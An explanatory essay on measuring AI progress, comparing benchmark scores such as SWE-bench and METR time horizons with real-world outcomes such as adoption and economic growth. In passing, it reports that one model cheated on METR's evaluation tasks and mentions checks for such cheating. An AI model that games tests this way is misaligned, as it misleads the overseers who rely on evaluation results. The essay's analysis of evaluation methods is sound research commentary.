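# Judging the Speed of AI Progress: Benchmark Claims or Delivered Real-World Outcomes

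## What benchmark claims and delivered outcomes are

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly on published tests for several years, while their measured effects on finished work, firms and the economy have been smaller and harder to interpret. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how fast AI is advancing, and much of the disagreement is about whether to judge by benchmark claims or delivered outcomes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems. A benchmark claim is a public statement, based on a benchmark score, that a system has some ability. Delivered outcomes are results outside the test that somebody wanted, such as work that a client accepted, an afternoon saved, a patient helped or a product sold.

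Many steps lie between a benchmark claim and a delivered outcome. Software repair is a good example for counting them, because open-source programmers do this work in public and a bug-fixing score became a standard figure for AI companies to quote when they release a model.

### One repair, from report to user

Augustin (2019), in *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reported a small amount of unnecessary work in Django, a free framework for building websites. When a login attempt arrived without a username, Django's standard login routine still searched the database for a matching user and ran a slow password calculation. The discussion that followed was about timing, because login code sometimes does unnecessary work on purpose so that a stranger cannot tell from the delay whether an account exists. Augustin answered that separate login methods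 run different code and take different times anyway. He took on the change himself, and the project merged it into its main code. According to the closing entry in Django's public tracker, the software doesn't need to fetch a user unless somebody has supplied both a username and a password.

A merged change doesn't reach people who only use the software until it is released, and releases have their own checks. Benjamin (2020), in *SymPy 1.7rc1 release candidate is released*, announced a trial version of SymPy, a mathematics library, and asked users to test it with their own code for about a week before the final version came out. According to SymPy's *Release Notes for 1.7* (2020), people still using Python 2.7 could not install the new version, so they had to move to Python 3 to get any of its repairs.

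To fix a software bug, somebody has to notice and describe it, other people have to agree that it deserves attention, and somebody has to write a change. The change has to pass the project's tests and satisfy a maintainer (a person with authority over the code). The project then releases the change, and users install it and may benefit from it. A bug-fixing benchmark covers only writing the change and passing the tests.

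### How a benchmark works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark *SWE-bench* from histories like Augustin's. They collected about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, from twelve popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after each change and kept only the changes that made at least one failing test pass, which left 2,294 tasks.

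In each task the model receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. A script then applies the model's change and runs the tests that failed before the human repair, along with tests that passed before it and must still pass, to check that the new code has not broken something else. The change counts only if every test passes. The score is the percentage of tasks resolved, and in 2023 the best model, Claude 2, reached 1.96%. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a cleaned-up version released a year later. For this version, 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests, and rejected over two thirds of them. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, including Augustin's login change, from those that remained.

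A language model cannot open files or run code unaided. It works inside a harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model during a test, which supplies its tools, memory, instructions and budget. OpenAI pointed out that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on a 300-task subset of SWE-bench in an early harness and 28.3% in a later one. A published score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, so SWE-bench also runs every model in one minimal harness to compare the models alone.

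Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance. It includes choosing a good harness, prompts, spending limits and the number of permitted attempts. Weak elicitation makes a model look worse than it is. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that DeepSeek R1-0528 solved 33% of the tasks with the tools of their organisation, Epoch AI, compared with the 57.6% its developer had published using another harness. Strong elicitation can make a model look better than it is for ordinary users, who may never see the performance an expert team got with a large budget.

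Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can make a score misleading because a model that remembers an answer gets the same credit as one that works it out. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.2 reproduced the login change from a fragment of Augustin's report, including the new line that ends the routine early.

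A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the best result on SWE-bench Verified rose from about 60% of the human baseline in 2024 to nearly 100% in 2025. OpenAI, which counted the share of tasks solved, put the top score at 80.9% in February 2026, up from 74.9% six months earlier. The highest score a system can fairly reach can be below 100%, because some tests require something the task description leaves out. OpenAI found many tasks with this problem among those that models kept failing, and it stopped reporting the score. Epoch AI's catalogue page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels it "Flawed". Researchers usually respond to saturation by building a harder benchmark. The survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) names SWE-bench Pro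 and SWE-Lancer among the successors.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. It depends on the wording of the claim as much as on the test. According to figures gathered by Brand and Denain, 87% of SWE-bench Verified consists of bug fixes, an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour, and nearly half of the tasks come from Django. A high score is decent evidence that a system can repair small, clearly described faults in well-known Python projects. It is much weaker evidence that the system can do software engineering, which also includes designing new systems and finding out what a client with a vague request wants.

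### Kinds of evidence, from the test outward

Benchmarks like this one are at one end of a range, which is ordered below by distance from the test, not by quality. Researchers control the conditions close to the test and know what produced the result. Measurements further from the test are closer to what people want, but other causes increasingly affect the results.

The first kind of evidence comes from automatically scored tasks. Building a set of tasks can take months of expert screening, but afterwards anyone can test a new model on it for the price of the computing, often soon after the model's release. The results don't show whether a person would want the output or how well a system works outside prepared conditions. For example, Stanford HAI reports that robots have a success rate of 89.4% on a set of simulated handling tasks and 12% on real household tasks. The tasks differ as well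 as the settings, so the drop has more than one cause.

Some benchmarks use experts instead of a script to grade realistic tasks. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, specialists write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive, and reviewers must read a new set of results for every new model. That gives testers a reason to automate the grading, and the commonly quoted GDPval results come from a version in which a language model does it. Even with human graders, this method cannot show how the work would have turned out after a client's comments and a second draft, unless the test includes those steps.

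An open-world evaluation is a long trial on a real, loosely specified task. Researchers study a small number of these trials closely. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which an agent, a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, wrote a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's review. The agent was built on Claude Opus 4.6. The trial cost about $1,000 and took ten days, plus eight hours of staff time for set-up. An Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000. A single success cannot show how often the agent would succeed again or which of two models is better.

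In a field experiment, researchers randomly assign people or tasks to work with or without AI and compare the results. They have to recruit workers, usually pay them, and wait for real jobs to finish, which commonly takes months. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, ran one in early 2025. Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) notes that open-source developers in that experiment worked more slowly when they used AI. Field experiments come closest to showing cause and effect in actual work, but they cannot show the effects of models released later, or the effects on people unlike the participants.

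Deployment records show what a system has done in use, such as trips driven, code merged or customer calls closed. Operators already log this data daily, so collecting it takes little extra effort, but outsiders depend on what operators choose to publish. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company, provided about 450,000 trips a week across five US cities in 2025. This is a large-scale delivered outcome, but it doesn't show what the passengers would have done otherwise. It also doesn't show how the cars would perform elsewhere, because deployments so far have been in areas with mostly good weather and with remote staff who can take over.

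Economic statistics are the furthest measure from benchmarks. Governments already pay for the surveys behind figures on output, employment and productivity, so adding a question about AI costs the researchers who use the answers little. The figures come out months late, statisticians revise them, and an effect may take years to grow large enough to stand out. The figures alone cannot separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, trade, or anything else that moved the economy in the same quarter.

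### Ability, reliability, usefulness and adoption

These kinds of evidence also bear on different properties of a system, and arguments about AI progress often switch between them. Ability is what a system can do at least sometimes, under good conditions. Reliability is how often it succeeds on an ordinary attempt. A coding agent that fixes a difficult bug once in twenty tries is able to fix it but unreliable, and a programmer who must check all twenty changes may be worse off than without the agent. Usefulness is whether people are better off after paying for the system, checking its work and fixing its mistakes. Adoption is how many people use it, and for how much of what they do.

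None of these properties determines the others. Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. The first figure concerns reliability on certain tasks and the second concerns adoption, but even together they don't show how much time those 700 million people saved. The properties may also change at different speeds. Kapoor and colleagues cite measurements in which agents' average accuracy rose rapidly while their reliability rose far more slowly.

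### Level and rate

The level is how well systems perform at one date, and the rate is how fast that level changes. The speed of progress is a rate, but people easily confuse it with the level because a gap in level is much more visible.

In an invented example, the best systems pass 40% of a benchmark's tasks in the first year, 60% in the second and 80% in the third, while clients would accept their work on 10%, 30% and 50% of comparable jobs. Using the benchmark score to forecast accepted work would overestimate it by 30 percentage points each year. But both measures rise at the same rate, 20 points a year, with accepted work reaching each level a year and a half after the benchmark does.

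Now suppose that clients accept half of whatever passes, so that the second series is 20%, 30%, 40%. Accepted work gains 10 points a year and the benchmark gains 20, but both series double over the period. Whether accepted work is progressing more slowly depends on whether progress is measured in points or as percentage growth, and people who quote a rate of improvement do not always say which they mean. In real data, when project maintainers reviewed changes written by AI models from mid-2024 to late 2025, METR found that acceptance was about 24 points below the test scores, but found only weak evidence that it was rising more slowly.

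To estimate a rate of progress, researchers need the same measure on at least two dates, which is difficult to get from either benchmark or outcome records. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its harness for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, so a jump in scores across that month could reflect the new harness as well as better models. Near saturation, scores flatten whether or not the systems keep improving. Outcome records also reflect adoption. A company's volume of AI-written code can double in a year without any improvement in the model, because twice as many of its programmers use it.

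### The question and three answers to it

People disagree about which evidence to rely on when different measures of AI progress conflict. Some favor benchmarks because they are quick and repeatable and give every system the same tasks. Others favor delivered outcomes, reasoning that if the technology is meant to produce finished work, we should count finished work, even if the count comes late. A third group would test AI directly on real tasks, which is more realistic than a benchmark and doesn't require waiting for the economy to respond, but makes systems somewhat harder to compare. People in each group seldom reject the other evidence outright, but they differ over how much weight to give it and which errors they would rather risk.

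## The case for judging progress by benchmarks

People who build benchmarks defend them partly by asking what anyone would use instead. When a company releases a model, its customers and competitors want to know within days what it can do and whether it beats the last one. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, expects that demand to keep benchmarks in use whatever their flaws, and asks critics to imagine having none. His colleague Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team, is more optimistic and thinks that benchmarks will have more to measure as models become more capable.

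The first argument for benchmarks is that they produce results sooner than field experiments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an evaluation involves six attempts at every task, or about 1,000 in all, which would take about a day if nothing broke. With restarts and checks for cheating, it usually takes at least one to two weeks, while a field experiment takes months.

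A benchmark also gives every model the same tasks, so differences in scores come from the models and their harnesses. If two companies report different time savings from their AI systems, the difference may come from their staff or customers.

Benchmark scores also don't depend on how fast firms adopt AI. Testers can score a model before anyone has bought it, and even before its developer has released it. This was useful in November 2026, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. One of its main findings, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. On that index, the company's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9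 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The models behind the acceleration were unreleased, so they had no outside customers whose results anyone could count. However, outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR and Epoch have each developed a way to calculate a rate of progress from benchmark scores, which a statement like "1.9 times the earlier rate" requires.

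### METR's time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what a benchmark percentage meant in human terms.

To measure how long a task is, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, asks them to work as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable times, it relies on expert estimates. Then a model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.

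The next step is to fit a curve through the passes and failures. As METR (2026) explained in a March review of its statistics, the curve gives the probability *p* that a model completes a task of length *t*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

Each model has its own *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure looks for the pair of values that makes the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that twenty variants of one puzzle don't count as twenty separate pieces of evidence. The horizon at any other success rate follows from the same two numbers:

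$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For an invented model with an *h* of 8 hours and a *β* of 2/3, the curve predicts a success rate of 94% on tasks that take a person seven and a half minutes, 80% on one-hour tasks, 50% on eight-hour tasks and 20% on 64-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 8 × (1/4)^1.5, which is one hour. A company could truthfully advertise a horizon of either one hour or eight hours, so a horizon means almost nothing without its success rate.

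Suppose a successor comes out a year later with a 50% horizon of 64 hours. The horizon has grown eightfold, which is three doublings in twelve months, so the speed is one doubling every four months. METR calculates this speed across many models by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date.

An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people eight hours, not to how long the model works alone. METR's agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by somebody who knows the code. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. On tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the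 rest.

### How fast the horizon has doubled

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The ranges in the table are METR's confidence intervals, which it gave for only some periods.

| Models released | Doubling time, new task set | Doubling time, old task set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 195.8 days (162–223) |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days (107–161) | 165.3 days (129–211) |
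| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 108.9 days |

The doubling time is much shorter in the later periods on both task sets, which is evidence that progress sped up. But the two columns cover largely the same models, and changing the tasks was enough to shorten the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% on the new tasks, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. (For models from before 2023 it kept the old estimates, so the two figures in the top row are bound to be close.)

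The rate of progress in the January figures is probably also a little too high. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models more than those of early ones. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%.

By then the larger problem was a shortage of hard tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model in March, had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and no task in the set was longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated how long the rest would take. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to one half, so the estimate depends more on details of the analysis. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. In another check, METR changed every failure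 on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the fitted curve no longer had to be flatter to account for a few odd failures on easy tasks.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used. In June METR (2026) reported that the result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated.

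Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, compared with 88.6 in January's table, but METR changed both the tasks and the fitting in between, so the longer doubling time may not mean that progress has slowed.

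The trend holds for work that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Despite this uncertainty, the long trend is much better established than any recent speed-up or slowdown. In January, one of the original paper's main authors complained in a piece for METR (2026) that many people overstate the precision of the horizons, but still stood by the core results. Both can be true because doubling time depends only on the ratios between horizons. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would not change. An error that affects just the newest model does more harm. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, which is one doubling too many or too few. That matters little over the whole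 period since 2019, with about a dozen doublings, but it could change the answer considerably over a single year with three or four.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to tasks beyond software, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

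### FrontierMath and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's method deals with a different obstacle. Most benchmarks stop measuring progress once models score near the maximum. Tier 4 is the hardest group of problems in Epoch's FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 came out in July 2025, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 98% and calls the benchmark saturated, and Epoch agrees. The 5% and 97.6% scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first is for the original 50 problems and the second is for a set of 43 that Epoch had corrected in June. But corrections alone could not produce a rise of that size.

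Tier 4 was therefore useful for measuring speed for little more than a year. The best score rose by over 90 points in fourteen months, which left less than three points to gain. Before July 2025, Tier 4 would have been just as unhelpful, because GPT-2 and GPT-4 would both have scored about zero even though GPT-4 is far more capable.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by joining benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale. They give each model *m* a single ability value *C*, and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

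$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the same S-shaped curve that METR uses, with benchmark difficulty in place of human working time. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a benchmark scores 50% on it. A small slope means the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks, so scores rise gradually as ability increases.

If an easier benchmark has difficulty 1 and a harder one has difficulty 3, both with slope 2, a model of ability 1 scores 50% on the easier benchmark and 2% on the harder one. A model of ability 2 scores 88% and 12%, and a model of ability 3 scores 98% and 50%. Ability rises by one each time, but someone who watched only the easier benchmark would see a gain of 38 points and then 10, and might conclude that progress had stalled. On the harder benchmark, the gains are 10 and then 38, which looks like a sudden acceleration.

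Nobody knows *C*, *D* or *α* in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, by finding the values that best reproduced the scores. This works only because the benchmarks overlap in the models they tested. A model from 2023 and a model from 2025 may have no benchmark in common, but they can be linked through other models that share benchmarks with each of them. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so a steady rise over time is a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

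Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a year of progress was about half the distance between them. When the researchers allowed the trend to change speed once, the best fit put the change in April 2024, with progress of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after, 1.95 times as fast. METR found a similar change in 2024, from a doubling every seven months to one every four. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, although both rely mainly on technical tasks with clear right answers. Ho and colleagues also tested their method on simulated histories with no acceleration, and it wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of them on average. They recommend using the method as an alarm that should prompt further investigation.

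Epoch publishes the continuously updated version, on a different numerical scale, as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts growth after April 2024 at about 15 points a year, and an Epoch data insight from September 2026 gives 14 points a year since September 2024. According to Epoch's pages on the index, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is close to the usual yearly gain, although Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to finished over almost the same months. Tier 4 alone would have suggested a huge jump in ability followed by no further progress.

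A combined index still needs hard benchmarks, because if every benchmark in it were saturated, the equation could no longer distinguish the best models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) accepts that it no longer works to build benchmarks from text-only questions that are easy to grade and that a human expert can answer within hours but a model can't. It proposes giving up at least one of these features. Epoch staff tried this by laying out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asking models which step of the manual first used each part. The top models scored around 40%. Another of Epoch's benchmarks uses mathematics problems that no person has solved but whose solutions a program can check. Epoch says that tests like these generally take more time and money, but Burnham responds that a good benchmark can last. Experts wrote GPQA, a set of graduate-level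 science questions, in late 2023, and he considers it to have saturated only in the winter of 2025. He also doesn't regard saturation as a failure, since it is useful to learn that models can already do everything in a benchmark.

### The problem of units

A more awkward objection is that an index point, unlike a kilogram, doesn't stand for a fixed amount of anything, so nobody can say how much a rise from 150 to 167 is. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty in the equation leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which they did by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. They concede that the number 3 on their scale is hard to interpret.

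This part of the objection matters little when comparing speeds. Although "15 points a year" doesn't mean much by itself, "twice as fast as before" does mean something, because changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't change the ratio between the two trends. The trend after April 2024 is still 1.95 times the trend before it.

But the step from 1 to 2 on the index may not be the same amount of progress as the step from 2 to 3. They are equal on the index because of the assumed shape of the curve and the benchmarks in the collection. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its influence, even though the questions would be the same. Their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so a surge in those fields would count for more than an equal surge in image understanding, for example. They also treat ability as one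 number, although models clearly have different strengths. Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall ability predicted, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Any of these features could produce an apparent acceleration, and changing the zero or the unit would not expose it.

One reply is to translate the points into something with a natural unit. Ho and colleagues compared their ability values with METR's horizons and found a close fit (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect) with the formula

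$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, so it doubles roughly every four months (the paper's main text gives five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four). Hours of human work are easier to grasp than points. But in a trend measured in doublings, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from 20 to 40, and a client might value those steps very differently.

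In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Epoch AI hopes that an extra index point at the frontier could be translated into some amount of revenue. Until somebody establishes that link, the index is good for ranking models and reasonably good for noticing a change of pace, but it can't show how much more useful a model has become.

### Why older benchmarks did not predict economic effects

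High benchmark scores have not so far transformed the economy as some people expected, and critics count this against benchmarks in general. Epoch's explanation is largely historical. Around 2016, researchers working on language models rarely thought the models could do economically useful work. They made their benchmarks cheap and simple, partly because simulating a job seemed pointless when no model could begin to do it. The models then improved faster than the researchers had expected, and people started to treat scores on these simple tests as forecasts about employment and growth.

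Burnham wrote a critique of benchmarks around 2019, and remembers that it wasn't clear then that they correlated with anything. He thinks the important ones are now far better chosen, and that most of the disappointment comes from expecting too much of them. A model that does well on GPQA can answer self-contained science questions of that kind, but GPQA was never designed to measure how much this helps a working scientist. He makes the same point about GDPval, whose tasks come with all the necessary documents and end with a written file. In his experience, models have become much better at such tasks over the past year, but he thinks it was foolish to expect a high score to mean that they could automate whole professions.

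Adamczewski is less sure that modest expectations solve the problem. He says that if he had known in 2020 that AI would answer GPQA questions, he would have predicted much larger effects on the economy than followed. He suspects that long, messy work may be inherently hard to turn into a benchmark, so even better-designed benchmarks will keep leading people to expect too much. Burnham replies that the scores gave an accurate overall picture, since investors have put enormous sums into AI and a growing number of consumers now pay for it.

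## The case for judging progress by delivered outcomes

People who judge AI by delivered outcomes agree that systems with high benchmark scores have changed the economy less than many expected, but they disagree about why. Some think benchmarks measure ability fairly well and firms need a long time to make use of it. Others think the expected effects haven't appeared because the systems lack some of the ability needed to produce them.

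### Methods, products and adoption

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, attributes the delay to how technologies spread. It separates AI methods, such as language models, from the applications companies build with them and from people's adoption of those applications. The three advance on different timescales. Because adoption of earlier technologies was slow and uncertain, Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative economic effects to take decades.

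Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with programming. Language models are the method, and a code editor with AI in it is a product. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Later, as people adapt to the technology, software might become extremely personalised. Narayanan pairs each stage with its own measurement: benchmarks for methods, uplift studies for products, surveys for early adoption and economic indicators for adaptation. (Uplift is the improvement in a person's results that comes from using AI.)

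On this view, we could learn little about the later stages even from a perfectly accurate benchmark. One of Narayanan's examples is the bar exam, which a model can pass without being able to practise law, because lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. If adoption is the slowest stage, it limits the overall pace, so doubling the speed of research might not bring the economic effects forward by much. In a later guide to the essay, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that both the benefits and the risks of AI arrive when people deploy it.

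*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that its progress has strict speed limits. Much of the disagreement depends on whether people will need to reorganise their work around AI, as they did with earlier technologies. An AI that could learn a new workplace by itself would do part of that reorganising.

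### Growth as the benchmark

In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a much more distant measure, the growth of the world economy. In *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue, then $13 billion a year, grew tenfold. Nadella replied that economic growth had to come first. If AI is like the Industrial Revolution, he said, it should produce similar growth, and "the real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%". He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for companies to announce that they had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.

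His reasoning was partly commercial. A company can build data centres and train models even if nobody wants the result, so he also watched the revenue from running models for customers, which shows demand. He thought the big winners should be the industries that use AI, and that technology companies would do well if those industries grew.

Patel calculated that 10% growth would add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Growth is therefore a coarse measure. An AI industry that added $1 trillion of output in a year would be a spectacular success, but it would raise growth by only one percentage point. Nadella's benchmark is a fair test of the claim that AI is a new Industrial Revolution, but it is much less useful for telling whether AI improved faster this year than last, since growth could stay far below 10% in both years.

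Nadella also expected capable AI to be deployed slowly because firms have to change how they work, an explanation close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He recalled that before email and spreadsheets, multinationals prepared forecasts by circulating faxes and office memos. According to *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, he remained doubtful about AGI in a later interview with Patel, where he called AI a "cognitive amplifier" and avoided endorsing AI companies' projections of $100 billion in revenue by 2027–28.

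### More impressive than useful

In November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models did very well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed "dramatically behind". He attributed this gap to the models themselves. In his example, a user asks a model to fix a bug and it introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model brings back the first.

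Sutskever suggested that the tests influence how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good grade. Researchers who want good scores at release may choose training tasks that resemble the tests, perhaps without intending to. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does well, and Sutskever and Patel expected the second student to have the better career.

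This explanation holds only if companies train towards the tests and the models are poor at applying what they learn to other work. If skill at competitions carried over fully to ordinary programming, the extra practice would do no harm. Sutskever offered the explanation as a possibility, and what he said about companies' training teams was partly hearsay. He still expected people to feel AI's economic impact very strongly.

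A week later, Patel (2025) wrote in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predicted, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predicted. He described a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher there replied that it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel thought this missed the point, because other laboratories prepare their slides differently and the biologist has a hundred other small tasks that change from day to day. Employers don't have to set up a training programme for each of these tasks when they hire a person.

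Patel called blaming the slow spread of technology a "cope", an excuse for abilities that the models lack. He borrowed an argument from the researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled immigrants start contributing to an unfamiliar economy right away. AI with similar abilities should be even easier to adopt, since it could read a firm's documents in minutes and wouldn't carry the usual risk of a bad hire. Firms would pay trillions of dollars a year for it. Patel put AI companies' revenue at about ten thousand times less than knowledge workers' wages, which total tens of trillions of dollars. That looks exaggerated, since Microsoft alone had reported $13 billion from AI early that year. The gap was probably nearer a factor of a thousand, which still supports his point.

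Patel's argument conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's. Poor economic results are good evidence of weak ability only if firms would quickly adopt a capable system. If adoption takes decades regardless of ability, early results will look much the same for strong and weak systems. Someone who expects slow adoption can still use outcomes to measure AI's impact, but not to show that benchmarks exaggerate its ability.

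The experience of people who face few obstacles to adoption can help us choose between the explanations. Patel (2025) reports spending over a hundred hours trying to build small AI tools for producing his podcast. He had no reluctant managers to persuade, yet he still found it hard to get humanlike work out of the models. But this is one person's experience with models from the first half of 2025, and expert opinion has shifted since. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how, after the scepticism of 2025, many experts suddenly began in early 2026 to predict an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI.

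### Succeeding half the time

In May 2026, METR's time-horizon chart put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, and many people on social media were alarmed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the chart's 50% success rate doesn't address reliable performance at all. He added that the chart covers only software tasks, and that software engineers may oversee projects lasting months or years.

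METR's formula implies that a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of one hour would have a 95% horizon of just under six minutes and a 99% horizon of about 29 seconds. The last two figures are extrapolations, and Marcus notes that there are no data at 95% or 99%.

Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long it takes to check the work. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours, the model does it in negligible time, and a reviewer catches every failure in one hour. The person then has to redo half the jobs, so the average job takes five hours instead of eight. If checking takes five hours, the average rises to nine, and the person would be faster without the model. If the output goes straight to a customer without being checked, half the delivered jobs are failures.

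Marcus's objection is strong against claims about how capable AI is but weaker against claims about how fast it is improving. Suppose a successor model's 50% horizon is eight times as long and the slope of the curve stays the same. Its 99% horizon is then also eight times as long, at about four minutes, so both horizons have doubled three times. Accounting for reliability would lower estimates of speed only if reliability were improving more slowly than average success, and the measurements Kapoor and colleagues cite suggest it is. The Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

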